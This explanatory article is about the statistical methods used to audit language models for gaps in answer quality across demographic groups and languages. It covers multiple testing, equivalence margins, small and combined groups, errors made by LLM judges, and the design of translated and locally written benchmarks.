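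The second study made 1,386 comparisons, and 25 were significant. If no model were biased and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, we would expect about 69. The low count doesn't show that the models are fairer than chance, because many of the tests had less than a 5% chance of a false alarm. Nearly half of the comparisons used only six cases, which keeps that chance at or below 3%. In others, the models gave almost every patient the same answer, so there were few differences to detect.

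Researchers can correct for the number of tests in several ways. The simplest is to divide the 5% level by that number, which here would require a p-value below 0.00004. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference.) Holm's method is slightly more lenient, applying this threshold to the smallest p-value and relaxing it step by step for the others, while keeping the chance of even one false alarm at 5%. A looser standard is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. This suits an audit that screens many groups for problems to investigate further.

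None of the 1,386 comparisons met even the looser standard. When the researchers applied Holm's method separately to each set of seven identities, six comparisons were statistically significant, and all six favored Black patients. In the one with the largest difference, a model called Beam rated Black women's pain 0.17 points higher than White men's.

These six results are weak evidence. The 50 clinician-written cases produced 102 sets of seven comparisons. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in each set, about five sets would contain one by chance, and the six results came from five sets. The consistent direction hints at a real difference, since 15 of the 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain higher than White patients' when the prompt stated race. But the typical difference was only 0.03 points, and models trained on similar text don't provide independent evidence.

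In the first study, Google's Gemma 3 rated the pain of White men slightly lower than that of each of the seven other identities. The researchers used two names for White men, and nearly the whole difference came from comparisons with "Greg Baker". The model rated the other identities' pain only 0.01 points higher on average than that of "Todd Walsh". If the study had used one name per group, and "Greg Baker" for White men, the difference could have looked like a bias against White men.

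### No gap found, or no large gap?

An audit can find no significant gap because it has too few cases. On the six-case set in the second study, no comparison could have been significant after correction, however biased the model was. Six cases allow only 2⁶ = 64 patterns of which patient did better, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. With seven comparisons, Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be no more than 0.007.

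An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a gap larger than some margin. The auditor chooses the margin, calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap, and concludes that the gap is smaller than the margin only if the whole interval lies inside it. With a margin of 3 points, the interval must lie between −3 and +3, so an interval from −1 to +2 passes. An interval from −20 to +20 fails, even though an ordinary test would find no significant difference.

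The audit's results differed between its two main outcomes. All 574 differences in pain ratings in the second study were equivalent to zero within one point. Young and Matthews acknowledge that this is a generous margin, since doctors generally treat a change of about two points as clinically important. But on the 50 clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. This is strong evidence that these models rated pain almost identically for every patient in this task.

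The evidence on opioids is weaker. In the first study, the confidence intervals extended as far as 25 points below zero and 20 above. Six cases were too few to show whether the models recommended strong opioids equally often for everyone or denied them to one in five Black patients who would have received them as White men. With 50 cases, 229 of 238 differences in how often the models offered an opioid were equivalent within 10 points, but only 170 were equivalent within 5.

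Equivalence is also easy to achieve when an outcome hardly varies. Nine of the 17 configurations offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so other patients could not be offered one much more often. An early version of the first study had a more serious flaw, because each case stated the patient's own pain rating. Two of the four models copied that rating every time, so they showed no racial gap without assessing the pain at all. The researchers removed the ratings before the main tests.

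Auditors should choose the margin before they see the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which measures whether models' behavior changes over time, follows this practice and also compares a model with itself to check for false alarms. Young and Matthews added the equivalence tests to their first study after a review of the first draft. Their main margins were round numbers, and they also reported stricter ones, which reduces the concern that they chose margins to fit the results. An auditor who chose the margin after seeing the results could have declared the groups equivalent in every comparison of opioid offers by picking 16.3 points.

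The configuration mattered far more than the patient's identity. When race and sex were stated, Gemma 3 gave the White man the high opioid dose in 6% of responses, while Meta's Llama 3.2 did so in 93%. The clinician recommended the low dose in all 50 cases, although a higher dose is not always worse care. A hospital that checked only for racial gaps could have approved Llama 3.2 even though it prescribed the high dose to nearly everyone.

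### Small and combined groups

A system may serve women well on average and older people well on average but still fail older women. Checking every combination quickly exhausts the data. Two genders, four races, five age bands and three levels of education make 2 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 120 groups. An audit of 6,000 answers from real users would have only 50 per group if they were spread evenly. With 80% of answers correct, the margin of error for each group is:

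1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.11, or 11 points

A margin of error of 3 points would require about 680 answers per group, or 82,000 in total. A paired-prompt audit can partly avoid this problem by sending every request under all 120 identities, but a study of real users is limited to the users in its data.

The highest and lowest group scores are especially misleading. If all 120 groups truly had 80% accuracy, chance alone would typically produce a lowest score of about 64% and a highest of about 94%, a gap of 30 points.

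Morla and colleagues made a version of this mistake in a draft of their own benchmark. They found that the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of the same prompt, and took this as evidence of substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are further apart, on average, than two random numbers are. For normally distributed scores with no bias, the expected ratio is already 2.25. The published version compares gaps across equal numbers of scores.

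A multilevel model gives better estimates for small groups by borrowing information from the others. In its simplest form:

estimate = overall average + w × (group's score − overall average), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true scores, and s is the standard error of this group's score. Suppose τ is 3 points. A group with 50 answers has a standard error of 5.7 points, so w is 0.22. If it scored 64% when the overall average was 80%, the estimate would be 76.5%. With 1,000 answers, w would be 0.85 and the estimate 66.4%. The more answers a group has, the closer the estimate is to the group's own score.

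A fuller model replaces the overall average with a prediction based on the group's traits. It estimates the score of older Hispanic women partly from the scores of other older people, other Hispanic people and other women. Herlihy and colleagues tested a related method that uses regression to decide how far to pull each group's score toward such a prediction. Their data on 5,000 diabetes patients included 2,689 women but only six Hispanic women over 80. The regression and two simpler shrinkage methods were much more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer.

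Multilevel estimates are more accurate on average, but they can hide an unusual group. In the exam experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, adding the separate effects of education and nationality predicts a score of 92.4% for Claude 3 Opus with a less educated Iranian user, but the actual score was 69.3%. If the researchers had asked only 50 questions, a multilevel model that assumed groups typically differ from the prediction by about 3 points would have estimated 88%. With the 1,000 questions they did ask, it would have estimated about 74%. The method assumes that these differences come from one common distribution, usually a bell curve, and a single group with a severe problem violates that assumption.

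Auditors often want to know whether a combination of traits has an effect beyond the separate effects of each trait added together. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, show that a common test for this gives many false alarms. The test flags a combination if its scores are further from the average than those of either trait alone, which can happen when two separate effects add up. In artificial data with no such extra effect, the test wrongly flagged 66 of 738 combinations on average.

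A standard multilevel method also performed poorly when the researchers rounded the scores to whole numbers, as on a questionnaire. It flagged at least one combination in 97% of datasets built without combined effects, partly because rounding creates small departures from simple addition. Rahul and colleagues studied how models judge people described to them, but percentages of correct answers can cause a similar problem. If each of two traits raises accuracy from 92% to 98%, simple addition predicts an impossible 104% for the two together.

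The result can also depend on how the analysis handles differences between AI models. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) pooled simulated mental-health patients from four models. Demographic traits appeared to have combined effects when the analysis allowed the traits' effects to differ between models, but the evidence for this disappeared when it allowed only the models' overall scores to differ.

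The total loss of accuracy matters more to the people affected than whether two effects add up or also produce an extra loss together. Someone who loses 3 points of accuracy because of their age and 3 because of their dialect gets answers that are 6 points less accurate. Knowing whether there is an extra combined effect helps developers find the cause, because if there is one, fixing the two separate problems may not be enough.

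## Who scores the answers, and is the scoring equally reliable for every group?

People and programs that score answers make mistakes. For example, if an auditor deletes the warning signs of an emergency from an answer, the scorer may not notice the omission and so may not lower the score. If scorers make more mistakes for one group than for another, an audit can report a false gap or miss a real one.

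### Five ways to score an answer

A program can score an exam question by comparing the answer with a known correct one. This is inexpensive and consistent, but it works only for questions with short, definite answers and doesn't measure tone. Errors often come from the software that reads the answer. For example, a program that looks for "3.5" will mark a German answer of "3,5" wrong, even though Germans write the number that way.

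An expert can list what a good answer to an open question must contain. For the traveler with the aching calf, a doctor might list the possible clot, the same-day appointment and the emergency signs. A checklist helps catch omissions, but it reflects its author's circumstances. If it requires the advice "call 911", a good answer that gives a user in India the local emergency number, 112, will lose a mark.

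Users can also rate the answers themselves. They know better than an expert whether a reply was clear or insulting to them, though they may like a confident answer that is wrong. Different groups may use the same scale differently. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, point out that 3.5 stars on the Japanese restaurant site Tabelog often means excellent food, while 4.5 on Google Maps in the United States is ordinary.

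The measure closest to what the user wanted is success at the task, for example whether a tenant who used a chatbot's letter got the deposit back. But success also depends on the landlord and on whether the tenant can afford to go to court, so people with less money may succeed less often with an identical letter.

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores another model's answers. It can rate huge numbers of answers on any criterion, but its accuracy can vary with the language, style and subject of the text.

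### How a judge can create a gap

Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of questions correctly in each of two languages. The judge scoring the answers never passes a wrong one, but it fails 5% of the correct answers in the first language and 15% in the second. It passes 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of answers in the first language and 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% in the second. The judge's errors cause the whole 8-point gap, and asking more questions would shrink the margin of error without removing the gap.

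Human graders can uncover the problem by checking a random sample of answers in each language. The sample gives the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of correct answers it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of wrong answers it fails. The pass rate depends on both:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

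In the first language this is (0.76 + 1 − 1) / (0.95 + 1 − 1) = 0.80, and in the second it is 0.68 / 0.85 = 0.80, so the gap disappears. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and show how to calculate a margin of error that allows for the limited number of human checks.

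That margin can be wide. If people check 250 answers in each language and find about 200 correct, the corrected gap has a margin of about ±5.3 points, however many answers the judge scores. The human grades alone would give ±7.0 points, so the judge improves precision only modestly in this example.

An auditor could save money by estimating one set of error rates for both languages, but this would widen the false gap to 9 points. Using the average sensitivity of 90% would change the measured rates to about 84% and 76%.

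*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the errors can be much larger on real data. It compares two models rather than two groups of users, but the arithmetic is the same. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions. The judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, because the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Another correction method correctly put Gemma ahead but made the difference three times too large.

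Uneven judging errors can also hide a real gap in accuracy. Suppose the chatbot's true accuracy is 80% in one language and 70% in the other. If the judge passes every correct answer, plus 10% of the wrong ones in the first language and 40% in the second, the chatbot scores 82% in both.

Audits within one language carry less of this risk. When only the user's name changes and the judge doesn't see it, the judge has no direct way to treat the groups differently. If its error rates are the same for both groups, the measured gap is the real gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so the errors shrink a real gap but cannot create a false one. The error rates may differ between groups if the answers differ in style. For example, if the chatbot used simpler words with women, a judge that favors technical wording would mark more of the correct answers given to women as wrong.

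### Judges in different languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five LLM judges grade reference answers to five kinds of task, in 25 languages altogether. Fu and Liu treated these answers as correct, so they counted every verdict of "incorrect" as a judging error. GPT-4o accepted 92% of the answers to reading questions but only 66% of the summaries.

The judges' verdicts on the same answer often changed with the language. Fu and Liu measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and found an average of about 0.3. Kappa doesn't show how large a false gap between languages would be, so an auditor needs the pass rate in each language. When almost every verdict is the same, a few scattered failures are enough to produce a low kappa. As a judge, GPT-3.5 passed nearly 98% of the reading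 answers, so its pass rates must have been close in most languages, yet its kappa was only 0.14.

The bias can also favor the languages in which models are weakest. Zhou, Resck and colleagues gave eight judges the same answers in 23 languages, using professional human translations. Hindi and Hebrew versions scored about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher on a five-point scale than Italian, French and Spanish ones. In general, the less text a language had on the web, the higher its scores. GPT-4.1-mini, tested separately, showed the same pattern. If a chatbot gave Hindi speakers worse answers, a judge like this could hide the difference.

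The usual check on a judge measures how often it prefers the better of two answers in the same language, so it would not reveal a judge that scores everything in that language too generously. One of the judges picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed at the same pass mark. The researchers found that judges tended to give higher scores when they were less certain about the text, although this didn't explain the whole difference between languages.

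These results may conflict less than they seem to. Fu and Liu used only correct answers, while Zhou, Resck and colleagues used good and bad ones. A judge that is weak in a language could both fail more correct answers and pass more wrong ones.

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven judges, including GPT-5.1, choose between a right and a wrong answer in 15 languages. The judges were more accurate in European languages than in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the judges did little better than guessing. Differences in accuracy between languages were smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology and business.

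Researchers often fail to check LLM judges where errors are most likely. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges in such settings. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but some did not do so for every language they judged. One team built a judge for five languages and checked it only in English. Eight papers reported no check of any kind, and in three of these the judge scored answers in languages with little training data, including Nepali and Yoruba.

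Cheaper fixes have limits. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found that translating answers into English before judging them was adequate for well-resourced languages but less reliable for others. Translation may also tidy up clumsy wording that should have lowered the score. *BabelJudge* (2026) avoids human grading by damaging good answers and testing whether the judge prefers the originals. Because it compares answers in pairs, it can miss a judge that is too generous to every answer in a language. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) shows that taking a majority vote among several judges helps less when they make the same mistakes.

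### OpenAI's check of its judge

In the name study, Eloundou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of harmful stereotypes with crowdworkers' average ratings. For each comparison between two racial groups, they recruited equal numbers of raters from both groups.

| Comparison | Correlation with human ratings | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
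| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

The low rates of stereotyping measured with GPT-4o are therefore stronger evidence for gender than for race, and weakest for Hispanic users. Even the gender correlation may be too high, because the researchers chose 50 pairs of answers to cover the full range of GPT-4o's ratings, and such a sample tends to produce a higher correlation than a random one. Other companies' models mostly did no better as judges, though Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.69 on the Hispanic comparison.

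This check covered stereotypes and two features of style, not the quality scores.

### Accents and dialects

The scoring format can determine whether a judge detects a gap. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) examined how models that accept spoken questions respond to different accents. When judges scored the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, many answers got a 3, and scores did not differ significantly between accents overall. When judges had to choose between the answers to two accents, the answers to speakers with Eastern European accents won only 31.6% of comparisons and lost to those for every other accent. Human raters were more sensitive to these gaps than LLM judges. The answers tied on respectfulness in 88% of comparisons, so an audit of tone alone would have found little.

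A text's dialect may also influence a judge. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji, who wrote 260 groups of sentences in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They had ten models assess the writers as possible tenants, neighbors and roommates, and found that models can associate dialects with different stereotypes. Including two Nigerian varieties helps separate race from prestige, which change together when a study compares only African American and Standard American English.

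Orji argues that any difference must come from the dialect because the four versions mean the same thing. But as with the rewritten tweets, sentences with the same meaning can still differ in formality or length. The model in the experiment judges people rather than answers, but the experiment still gives auditors a reason to test whether a judge scores the same answer differently when the question is in another dialect.

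### When human raters disagree

Correcting a judge against human grades assumes that people agree on the right grade. They usually agree about arithmetic, but often disagree about whether a reply is rude or unsafe.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of an angry Reddit comment about old men in politics telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was on a five-point scale. All the men chose the second or third point. Two women found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle, and one found it very offensive. Both groups had the same average, so an auditor who kept only the averages would miss how sharply the women disagreed. Eight people are too few to show how men and women differ in general.

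Lora Aroyo and colleagues built the DICES dataset in 2023 to preserve disagreement among raters. In one part, 123 Americans rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. In the other, 173 people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. Christopher Homan and colleagues analyzed these ratings with multilevel models and found that race and gender had a combined effect on the ratings, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. A panel of three or four raters per conversation would have been too small to show this.

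PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, does something similar for preferences. Kearney and colleagues took the conversations they placed before their test questions from this dataset. Kirk's team recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Most of them talked with some of 21 language models, scored competing replies from 1 to 100, and continued with the reply they liked best. The ranking of the models depended partly on whose scores the researchers counted. Participants also chose their own topics, so differences between groups partly reflect what they asked about.

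### Can a model stand in for a group's raters?

Recruiting raters from every group is expensive, so some researchers instead tell a model to rate as, say, a Black woman would, a method called sociodemographic prompting. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this on 23 openly available models, using 43,402 ratings by 971 people. These people rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were and how intimate tweets were. For each text, the researchers compared the spread of a model's ratings with that of the real group's.

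When given no instruction about identity, the models generally gave ratings closest to those of white and college-educated raters, and equally close to those of men and women. A model judging without such an instruction therefore doesn't reflect all groups equally.

For models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, telling them to rate as a member of a particular group made almost no difference on average. But it moved their ratings closer to those of white raters and men, and further from those of Black raters, Asian raters and women. Agreement fell most on offensiveness. When told to rate as a Black person, the models were about 0.3 of a step further from Black raters' judgments, on the five-step scale, than when given no identity. For Black women, the gap grew by about 0.35 of a step.

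The models seem to have exaggerated how readily each group takes offense. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters rated offensiveness 0.052 above the overall average, but telling the models to rate as a Black person raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, but telling the models to rate as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

Adding an identity usually brought the models' politeness ratings closer to people's. Without one, the models rated the emails as much less polite than people did, and almost any identity raised their ratings. This corrected a general error but didn't capture how the groups differed.

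Models without instruction training moved closer to every group's ratings on average, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that this training causes the uneven effect. But those models matched the ratings less well to begin with, so they are a poor substitute. Each text had about six ratings, so a group's view of one text often came from very few people. The study also used only English texts, and none of the tasks involved rating a chatbot's answers. Even so, the results give auditors good reason not to replace human raters with a prompted model, especially for minority groups.

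### One standard or several?

Fu and Liu argue that a judge's verdict should depend on what an answer says, not the language it is in. A common standard makes scores comparable. It also protects users who are used to poor answers in their language. They may rate a mediocre answer highly, so scoring by their own standard could hide the worse service they receive.

The opposing argument is that someone has to set a common standard, and the majority is likely to set it. If most raters find a reply polite but the people who receive it find it insulting, the majority's opinion doesn't improve the service they received.

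Whether to apply a common standard or use raters from the user's own group depends on what the auditor is scoring. A common standard makes sense for checking whether an answer leaves out the signs of a blood clot, because the reader's background doesn't affect that. Whether an answer sounds condescending depends partly on the reader, so raters from the user's own group are better placed to judge it.

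An auditor can also have raters from both groups score the answers that each group received, although this takes bilingual raters if the groups use different languages. Suppose group A's raters give an average of 4.2 to group A's answers and 4.0 to group B's, while group B's raters give them 3.7 and 3.5. If each group had rated only its own answers, the gap would have been 4.2 − 3.5 = 0.7 points. But both sets of raters score group A's answers only 0.2 points higher, and the other 0.5 arises because group B's raters mark more strictly. If the two sets of raters disagree about which group's answers are better, the auditor needs to report both results, because averaging them could hide the disagreement and make the answers look equally good.

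## How can answer quality be compared across languages?

If a model scores 80% on an English test and 65% on a Swahili one, it may be worse at Swahili, or the Swahili test may be harder. The scores are comparable only if the tests are equally difficult and cover things that matter to speakers of both languages. Meeting both conditions at once is hard. The obvious way to keep the difficulty equal is to use the same questions, but an exam written for American students covers little of what people in Kenya need to know.

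Researchers use three main designs. The cheapest way to cover many languages is to translate an English test. This produces parallel items (the same question in every language), but translation can make a question harder, easier or pointless. In the second design, speakers of each language write new questions. The test can then cover local life, but nobody can be sure that the Swahili questions are as hard as the English ones. The third design asks the same practical question, such as how to register to vote in Texas, in two languages spoken in one country, so the right answer is the same for everyone. But experts have to establish that answer and check the replies against it, and the result covers only those two languages and that subject.

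### What translation does to a test

Some questions can't be translated into every language. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in 141 language varieties, includes a set of questions translated from English. The researchers had to drop one about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. They dropped two more from the version in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language that has no words for north, south, east and west.

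Other questions can be translated but concern American life. The best-known exam for language models, MMLU, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including US history and US law. For *Global MMLU* (2024), Singh, Romanou and colleagues had 200 people review a sample of 2,850 questions, 50 from each subject. The reviewers judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. The share requiring such knowledge ranged from about 3% in science and mathematics to 68% in the humanities. Of the questions tied to a single region, 85% concerned North America or Europe.

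The researchers then ranked 14 models on the culturally specific questions and compared this with the ranking on the whole sample. The two rankings differed by an average of 5.7 rank changes per language, compared with 3.4 when they ranked the models on the remaining questions.

Some of this difference in rankings would arise even if cultural content did not distort them. The remaining questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall one. Humanities questions also make up 56% of the culturally specific set but only 10% of the remaining questions, so a model that is good at humanities could rise in the ranking on the culturally specific set whatever it knows about American culture. The count of Western questions is a more solid finding than the difference in rankings.

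Translation quality also differed between languages. Singh and colleagues had professional translations or edits for 14 languages and volunteers' corrections to part of the test for 11 others. For the remaining 16, including Somali, they relied on Google Translate. A low score in Somali could therefore reflect translation errors as well as the model's weakness in the language.

*MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same procedure to translate 11,829 questions into 28 languages. The questions came from a harder version of MMLU, with up to ten answer choices. Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated them, then criticized and revised its own translations, and a second model looked for serious errors. In 15 languages, two professional translators rated a sample of 280 questions for accuracy, fluency and completeness. Accuracy averaged 4.70 out of 5 in Chinese and 4.14 in Wolof, which is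 spoken in Senegal, so the same procedure produced better translations in some languages than in others. The project cost nearly $80,000, including the tests of 36 models.

Xuan and colleagues report gaps of up to 24.3% between languages with a lot of online text and those with little. But low scores can have causes other than a lack of knowledge. Some models scored as low as 0.6% in certain African languages, when guessing among ten choices would earn about 10%. They probably failed to give an answer that the scoring software could read. GPT-4o scored 59.9% in English and 69.6% in German on the same questions. It is unlikely to know more in German, so a similar problem may have lowered its English score.

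### Human and machine translations

The choice of translator can change the size of the gap between English and other languages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 "decision models", which are language models trained to choose between given options and to state a probability for each. The models answered the same questions in English, in a human translation and in one by a large language model. They did better on the machine translation in all 23 combinations of test and language compared, though only 12 of the differences were statistically significant. On a reading test called Belebele, they answered 98.8% of questions correctly in English, 97.7% in the machine translations and 94.1% in the human ones. For Tamil, the gap with English was 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 with the machine translation.

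By contrast, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) found in *MultiLoKo* that every model they tested did worse on machine translations than on human ones, losing between 2% and 34% of its score.

Hupkes and Bogoychev used Google Translate and asked for short answers, such as names, that had to match the expected ones exactly, so a mistranslated name could make a question impossible to answer correctly. Du and colleagues instead used a language model to translate multiple-choice questions. They suspect that its translations stay close to the English wording, which is easy for other models to process.

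Poorly translated test questions can exaggerate the gap in answer quality between languages, and fluent translations that still sound like English can hide it. MMLU-ProX may understate the gaps in this second way, since people who write to a chatbot in Tamil don't normally write Tamil that reads like a machine translation from English.

### Finding questions that are unfairly hard in one language

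Educational testers find translated questions that behave differently from the rest by comparing people who have the same total score but took the test in different languages. If one group does much better on a particular question, testers say the question shows differential item functioning.

The method also works when the test takers are AI models. Suppose 100 models take a test in English and again in Swahili, and their total scores fall into three levels:

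| Total score | Models at this level in English | Models at this level in Swahili | Question A correct, both languages | Question B correct in English | Question B correct in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 50 | 40% | 40% | 15% |
| 60% | 30 | 30 | 60% | 60% | 35% |
| 80% | 50 | 20 | 80% | 80% | 55% |

Of all the models, 66% answer question A correctly in English and 54% in Swahili. This 12-point gap arises because more models have low total scores in Swahili. It disappears among models with the same total score, so nothing is wrong with question A in particular. On question B, 66% answer correctly in English and only 29% in Swahili, and a 25-point gap remains at every total score. A bilingual reader should check question B's translation for mistakes.

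The method fails when every question has the same bias. Suppose the Swahili test is so badly worded that each model loses 20 points on every question. A model that scored 80% in English scores 60% in Swahili, and the tester compares it with models that scored 60% in English. Both groups get about 60% on each question, so the tester finds no faulty questions and concludes that the models know less in Swahili.

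More sophisticated statistics don't solve this. A standard formula for the chance of a correct answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the test taker's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. If the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If a bad translation raises b by 1, the chance falls to 27%. Only the difference between θ and b affects the result, so making every question harder by 1 has the same effect as making every test taker less able by 1, and you can't tell from the scores alone which happened. Bilingual people could take both versions, and if they also did worse in Swahili, the translation would be the likely cause.

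Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied this formula to about 100 small models that anyone can download. They found that, on average across ten languages, 48% of the questions in a school mathematics test were significantly harder or easier than in English. On a sample of Global MMLU in six languages, the figure was 32%, but it reached 69% in Swahili.

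To compare languages, Dhar and colleagues needed questions they could treat as fair, so they chose the quarter whose difficulty relative to the other questions varied least between languages. This is reasonable, but it doesn't solve the problem of uniform bias, because a question's relative difficulty can stay the same even if the whole test is harder in one language.

The researchers suggest retranslating or removing the faulty questions. Removing questions could erase evidence of a real gap, because a question can be harder in Swahili even when the translation is perfect. For example, if a model learned about vaccines mainly from English text, a question about them may be unusually hard for it in Swahili.

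### Questions written by speakers

Some researchers avoid translation by collecting existing questions. INCLUDE, built by Angelika Romanou and colleagues, takes questions from local exams in 44 languages. Exam boards wrote these questions for local residents, but a licensing exam in one country may be much harder than a school exam in another.

MultiLoKo has new questions in 31 languages. Hupkes and Bogoychev took passages from the most visited Wikipedia pages in each language and kept those on topics of local interest. Native speakers wrote 500 questions per language about these passages. Other speakers then reviewed the questions and tried to answer them.

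The best of the 11 models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered 34% of questions correctly on average, with a gap of 35 percentage points between its best and worst languages. GPT-4o had almost the same average but a gap of 49 points. Part of each gap may come from the questions, because some writers probably chose more obscure facts than others did.

Hupkes and Bogoychev also had translators put the local questions into English, which allows a fairer comparison. Gemini scored about 6 points higher when questions were asked in the local language. Someone who switches to English hoping for a better answer may therefore get a worse one to a local question. This depends on the model, since two versions of Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, did better in English.

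For some languages, a model's score on the local questions differed by as much as 22 points from its score on questions translated from English. The ranking of languages by difficulty also changed somewhat, with a correlation of 0.78 between the two versions, but the ranking of models stayed the same. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that a translated test may be good enough for choosing between models but is less suitable for deciding which languages need work. However, the models' average scores ranged from 2.5% to 34.4%, which made their ranking unlikely to change, and more closely matched models might well change places.

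*Global PIQA* combines both approaches. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries contributed in return for authorship. Speakers supplied 100 questions for each of 136 language varieties, and most groups wrote theirs without help from AI. About 60% of these questions involve local food, customs or other cultural knowledge. The project also has 103 questions that avoid such knowledge as far as possible. Gemini translated these from English into 131 varieties, and native speakers corrected the translations.

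A model that does well on the translated questions but badly on the local ones probably handles the language well but has too little information about its speakers' lives. The researchers caution that the local questions vary a lot in difficulty, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

### Where gaps remain in 2026

*Global PIQA* tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some averaged over 90% on both sets of questions. In all but six of the 131 language varieties, at least one model reached 90% on the translated questions. So a user who picks the right model should see only a small gap in basic reasoning for most of these languages.

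In a few languages, even the best model did badly. Raw scores are misleading here because the translated questions offer four choices and the local ones only two, so guessing gets 25% on the translated questions and 50% on the local ones. The figures in brackets rescale each score so that guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100, using the formula (score − guessing rate) / (100 − guessing rate) × 100.

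| Language | Best score on translated questions | Best score on local questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33% (11) | 65% (30) |
| Idoma | 37% (16) | 75% (50) |
| Isoko | 60% (47) | 96% (92) |
| Urhobo | 66% (55) | 89% (78) |
| Lingala | 92% (89) | 72% (44) |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% (93) | 76% (52) |

The first four are all Nigerian languages. In Ekpeye, the best model did little better than guessing on the translated questions. For Lingala and Plateau Malagasy, the weakness is in local knowledge. With only translated questions, speakers of both would have appeared well served.

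With about 100 questions per language, the margin of error is as much as 10 points. Picking the best of many models also tends to inflate each score. The translated questions began as machine translations, so they may be easier than questions people translated from scratch, as in the experiment by Du and colleagues.

In that experiment, 25 recent models that anyone can download scored lower in other languages than in English, by an average of 1.8 points in Spanish, 4.8 in Hindi, 7.3 in Swahili and 7.8 in Tamil. In Tamil, the eight models based on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 lost 15.4 points, while those based on Google's Gemma 4 lost 4.0. A Tamil speaker therefore has more to gain from choosing the right model than a Spanish speaker does.

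The loss also varied by skill. The models identified the topic of a text about as accurately in other languages as in English, but they were 9.8 points less accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another. On a test of recognizing toxic language, they lost 37 points in Swahili.

The models' stated confidence also fell by only about half as much as their accuracy. Du and colleagues set each model to answer only when its confidence was above the level at which its English answers were right 95% of the time. With the same setting, the answers in Tamil were right 90% of the time, so the share of wrong answers doubled.

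### The same question in two languages of one country

Questions about elections suit the third design well. An English speaker and a Spanish speaker in Ohio face the same deadlines and need the same documents, so a complete answer contains the same facts in both languages.

In September 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, published a test of this kind. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six AI models in both languages with 20 questions about each of ten US states, producing 2,400 answers. For each state, 15 questions were ordinary ones, such as whether someone can vote by mail, and five contained false or misleading claims about elections. The researchers compiled the correct answers to the ordinary questions from official sources, and seven analysts graded the models' replies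 against them.

In ISD's study, analysts rated 71% of the English answers accurate and complete, but only 55% of the Spanish ones. These figures cover only the 1,800 answers to ordinary questions. ISD's summary says that accuracy fell by "16 percent" in Spanish, but the difference is 16 percentage points.

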